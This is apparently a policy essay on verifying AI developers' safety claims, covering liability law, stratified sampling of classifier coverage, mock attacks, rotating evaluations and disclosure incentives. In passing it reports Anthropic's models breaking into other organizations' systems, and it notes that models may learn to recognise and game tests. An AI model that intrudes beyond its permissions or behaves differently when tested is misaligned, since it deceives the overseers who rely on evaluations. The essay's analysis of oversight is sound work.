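When an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the document contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors can be liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. Investors suing over an ordinary public statement, such as a blog post, generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

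Penalties for misleading investors can be large. In 2012 BP agreed to pay the SEC $525 million for telling investors that its Gulf of Mexico well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day when its own staff had much higher estimates.

A case against the software company SolarWinds suggests that precise wording can matter more than the type of document. After hackers used SolarWinds's product to enter its customers' networks, the SEC accused the company of misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. The claims about blog posts, press releases and podcasts failed because those statements were too general to mislead a reasonable investor. But the judge let the SEC pursue its claim about a page on the company's website that described specific practices, such as its rules on passwords and access. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, so no court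 decided whether that page was fraudulent.

Stricter liability can therefore lead a company to make vague safety statements, or lead its lawyers to list every conceivable danger, so that readers can't tell which ones worry the company. Securities law is also limited to protecting people who lose money on shares. A false claim about biological weapons safeguards might endanger the public for years without affecting the share price.

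Laws written for AI can cover dangers to the public, but their penalties are small so far. California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. If an exaggerated claim brought in $20 million of extra business, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every case. A $1 billion shareholder lawsuit would deter it if the developer's chance of losing were above 2 percent.

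Developers can also limit what the law covers, as Anthropic did with its thin, separate framework for California. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended that arrangement as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as designed to meet baseline legal requirements. The company designates this document, rather than its better-known Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law.

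Legislators could require companies to answer specific questions instead of letting each company decide what to say. They might ask for the share of internal agent activity that monitors cover, the longest period in the past year when a required safeguard was not running, and the number of serious alerts that staff had not yet examined. A company could not answer these questions with a statement of principles, and an inspector could check the answers. Companies could submit sensitive answers confidentially, with the same penalty for lying as in public ones.

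### Random checks and changing tests

Developers tend to show visitors their best examples. Random selection prevents this, but a simple random sample can easily miss a small gap in screening. Suppose a company's classifiers screen all conversations except those from contractors, which make up 0.5 percent of the total. An inspector who examined 100 conversations chosen at random from the whole company would have only a 39 percent chance of including at least one from a contractor. If the inspector instead examined five conversations from each group of users, they would find the gap every time.

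Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap affected contractors, so this kind of check might have found it within days. The inspector would still need a complete list of groups, preferably compiled from records of who can use the models, because the safety team's own list might omit the group it had overlooked.

Inspectors can also stage a mock attack and see whether anyone reacts. According to a 2015 ABC News report, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints, and screeners missed them in 67 of 70 tests. Passengers had seen the screening every day without learning how often it failed. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and plans to do so again. Such tests can disrupt real work, though, and they don't measure everyday vigilance if staff know when to expect them.

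Repeating the same test creates another opportunity to cheat. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency responded by adding tests that manufacturers could not predict. An AI model can learn to recognize a test even if nobody intends it to, so AI evaluators have at least as much reason to vary their tests.

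Changing the questions makes it harder to compare results across companies and years. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods already make evaluations hard to compare. A compromise is to keep half the questions and replace the rest each year. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in the old half and 75 percent in the new half, much of its good score on the old half probably came from preparation for the test. Evaluators could check that the two halves are equally difficult by trying both on an older model that has seen neither.

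### Rewarding the disclosure of failures

A company that looks for its own mistakes and reports them can receive a worse public rating as a result. Aviation reduces the penalty for reporting through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. Regulators give up the chance to punish some errors in order to learn about dangers before they cause a crash.

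AI developers similarly need to face a smaller penalty for disclosing an incident than for having it exposed. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of reputation if it discloses an incident and 5 if someone else exposes it. A company that cares only about its reputation will disclose when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. Embedded evaluators raise that chance. Graders could help by giving a company credit for finding serious failures itself, as long as it repairs them.

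Without that condition, a company could earn credit by admitting many trivial faults or by giving a flattering explanation of a real incident. After Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. A useful failure report therefore separates what happened from the company's opinion of the cause, and includes the number of records staff searched to find the failure.

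### A test for safety announcements

An outsider with no special access can still ask five questions about any new safety announcement:

1. Could the company have made it without doing the work?
2. If it contains a number, what is the denominator? If it contains none, how much of the company's activity does it cover?
3. What did the staff, money or computing power do before?
4. Which harm becomes less likely, and how?
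5. Who would notice if the measure lapsed?

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring plan does fairly well. It required the company to build detectors and assign staff to respond within a set time, and it addressed the kind of breach that had just occurred. Its 20 percent figure was clearly defined as a share of the computing power used by the monitored work. The announcement was weakest on what the monitoring displaced and on who outside OpenAI would learn of a missed alert.

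The White House Accord on Super Intelligence currently does worse at making safety signals follow risk. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) joined this set of voluntary commitments in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

A company could meet both requirements without doing any new safety work by renaming an existing group and signing a contract with an auditor who starts later. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. But Transluce's six-week assessment runs from early December to mid-January, and Apollo's four-month assessment will last until at least mid-March. On December 31, OpenAI could truthfully report that it had hired outside assessors, even though neither would have finished. Anthropic has somewhat more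 to show, since METR has already published critical reviews of Anthropic's work.

The two requirements don't specify a number of staff, a budget or a minimum share of a company's systems that auditors must examine, so one auditor with access to a single model would apparently be enough. They also don't specify whether a new team should be made up of new hires, so a company might staff it with engineers who had been repairing monitors. Competition for auditors could also be a problem. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if every signatory wanted six evaluators of its own, they would need 36 by the same date, from a field with few experienced people.

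It is also unclear which harms the Accord will make less likely. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for companies to hire their auditors. Until then, each company and its auditor will have to decide together what to check. Good standards could help quickly, for example by requiring tests of whether monitors cover all internal use of the most capable models.

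Because the commitments are voluntary, the government has no dedicated penalty to impose if a company ends its audits after a year. An auditor would notice, but could warn the public only if its contract allowed it to. The most useful thing the six companies could publish by December 31 is therefore the text of those contracts, including the terms on what auditors may see, what the company may redact, and whether an auditor may announce its dismissal.
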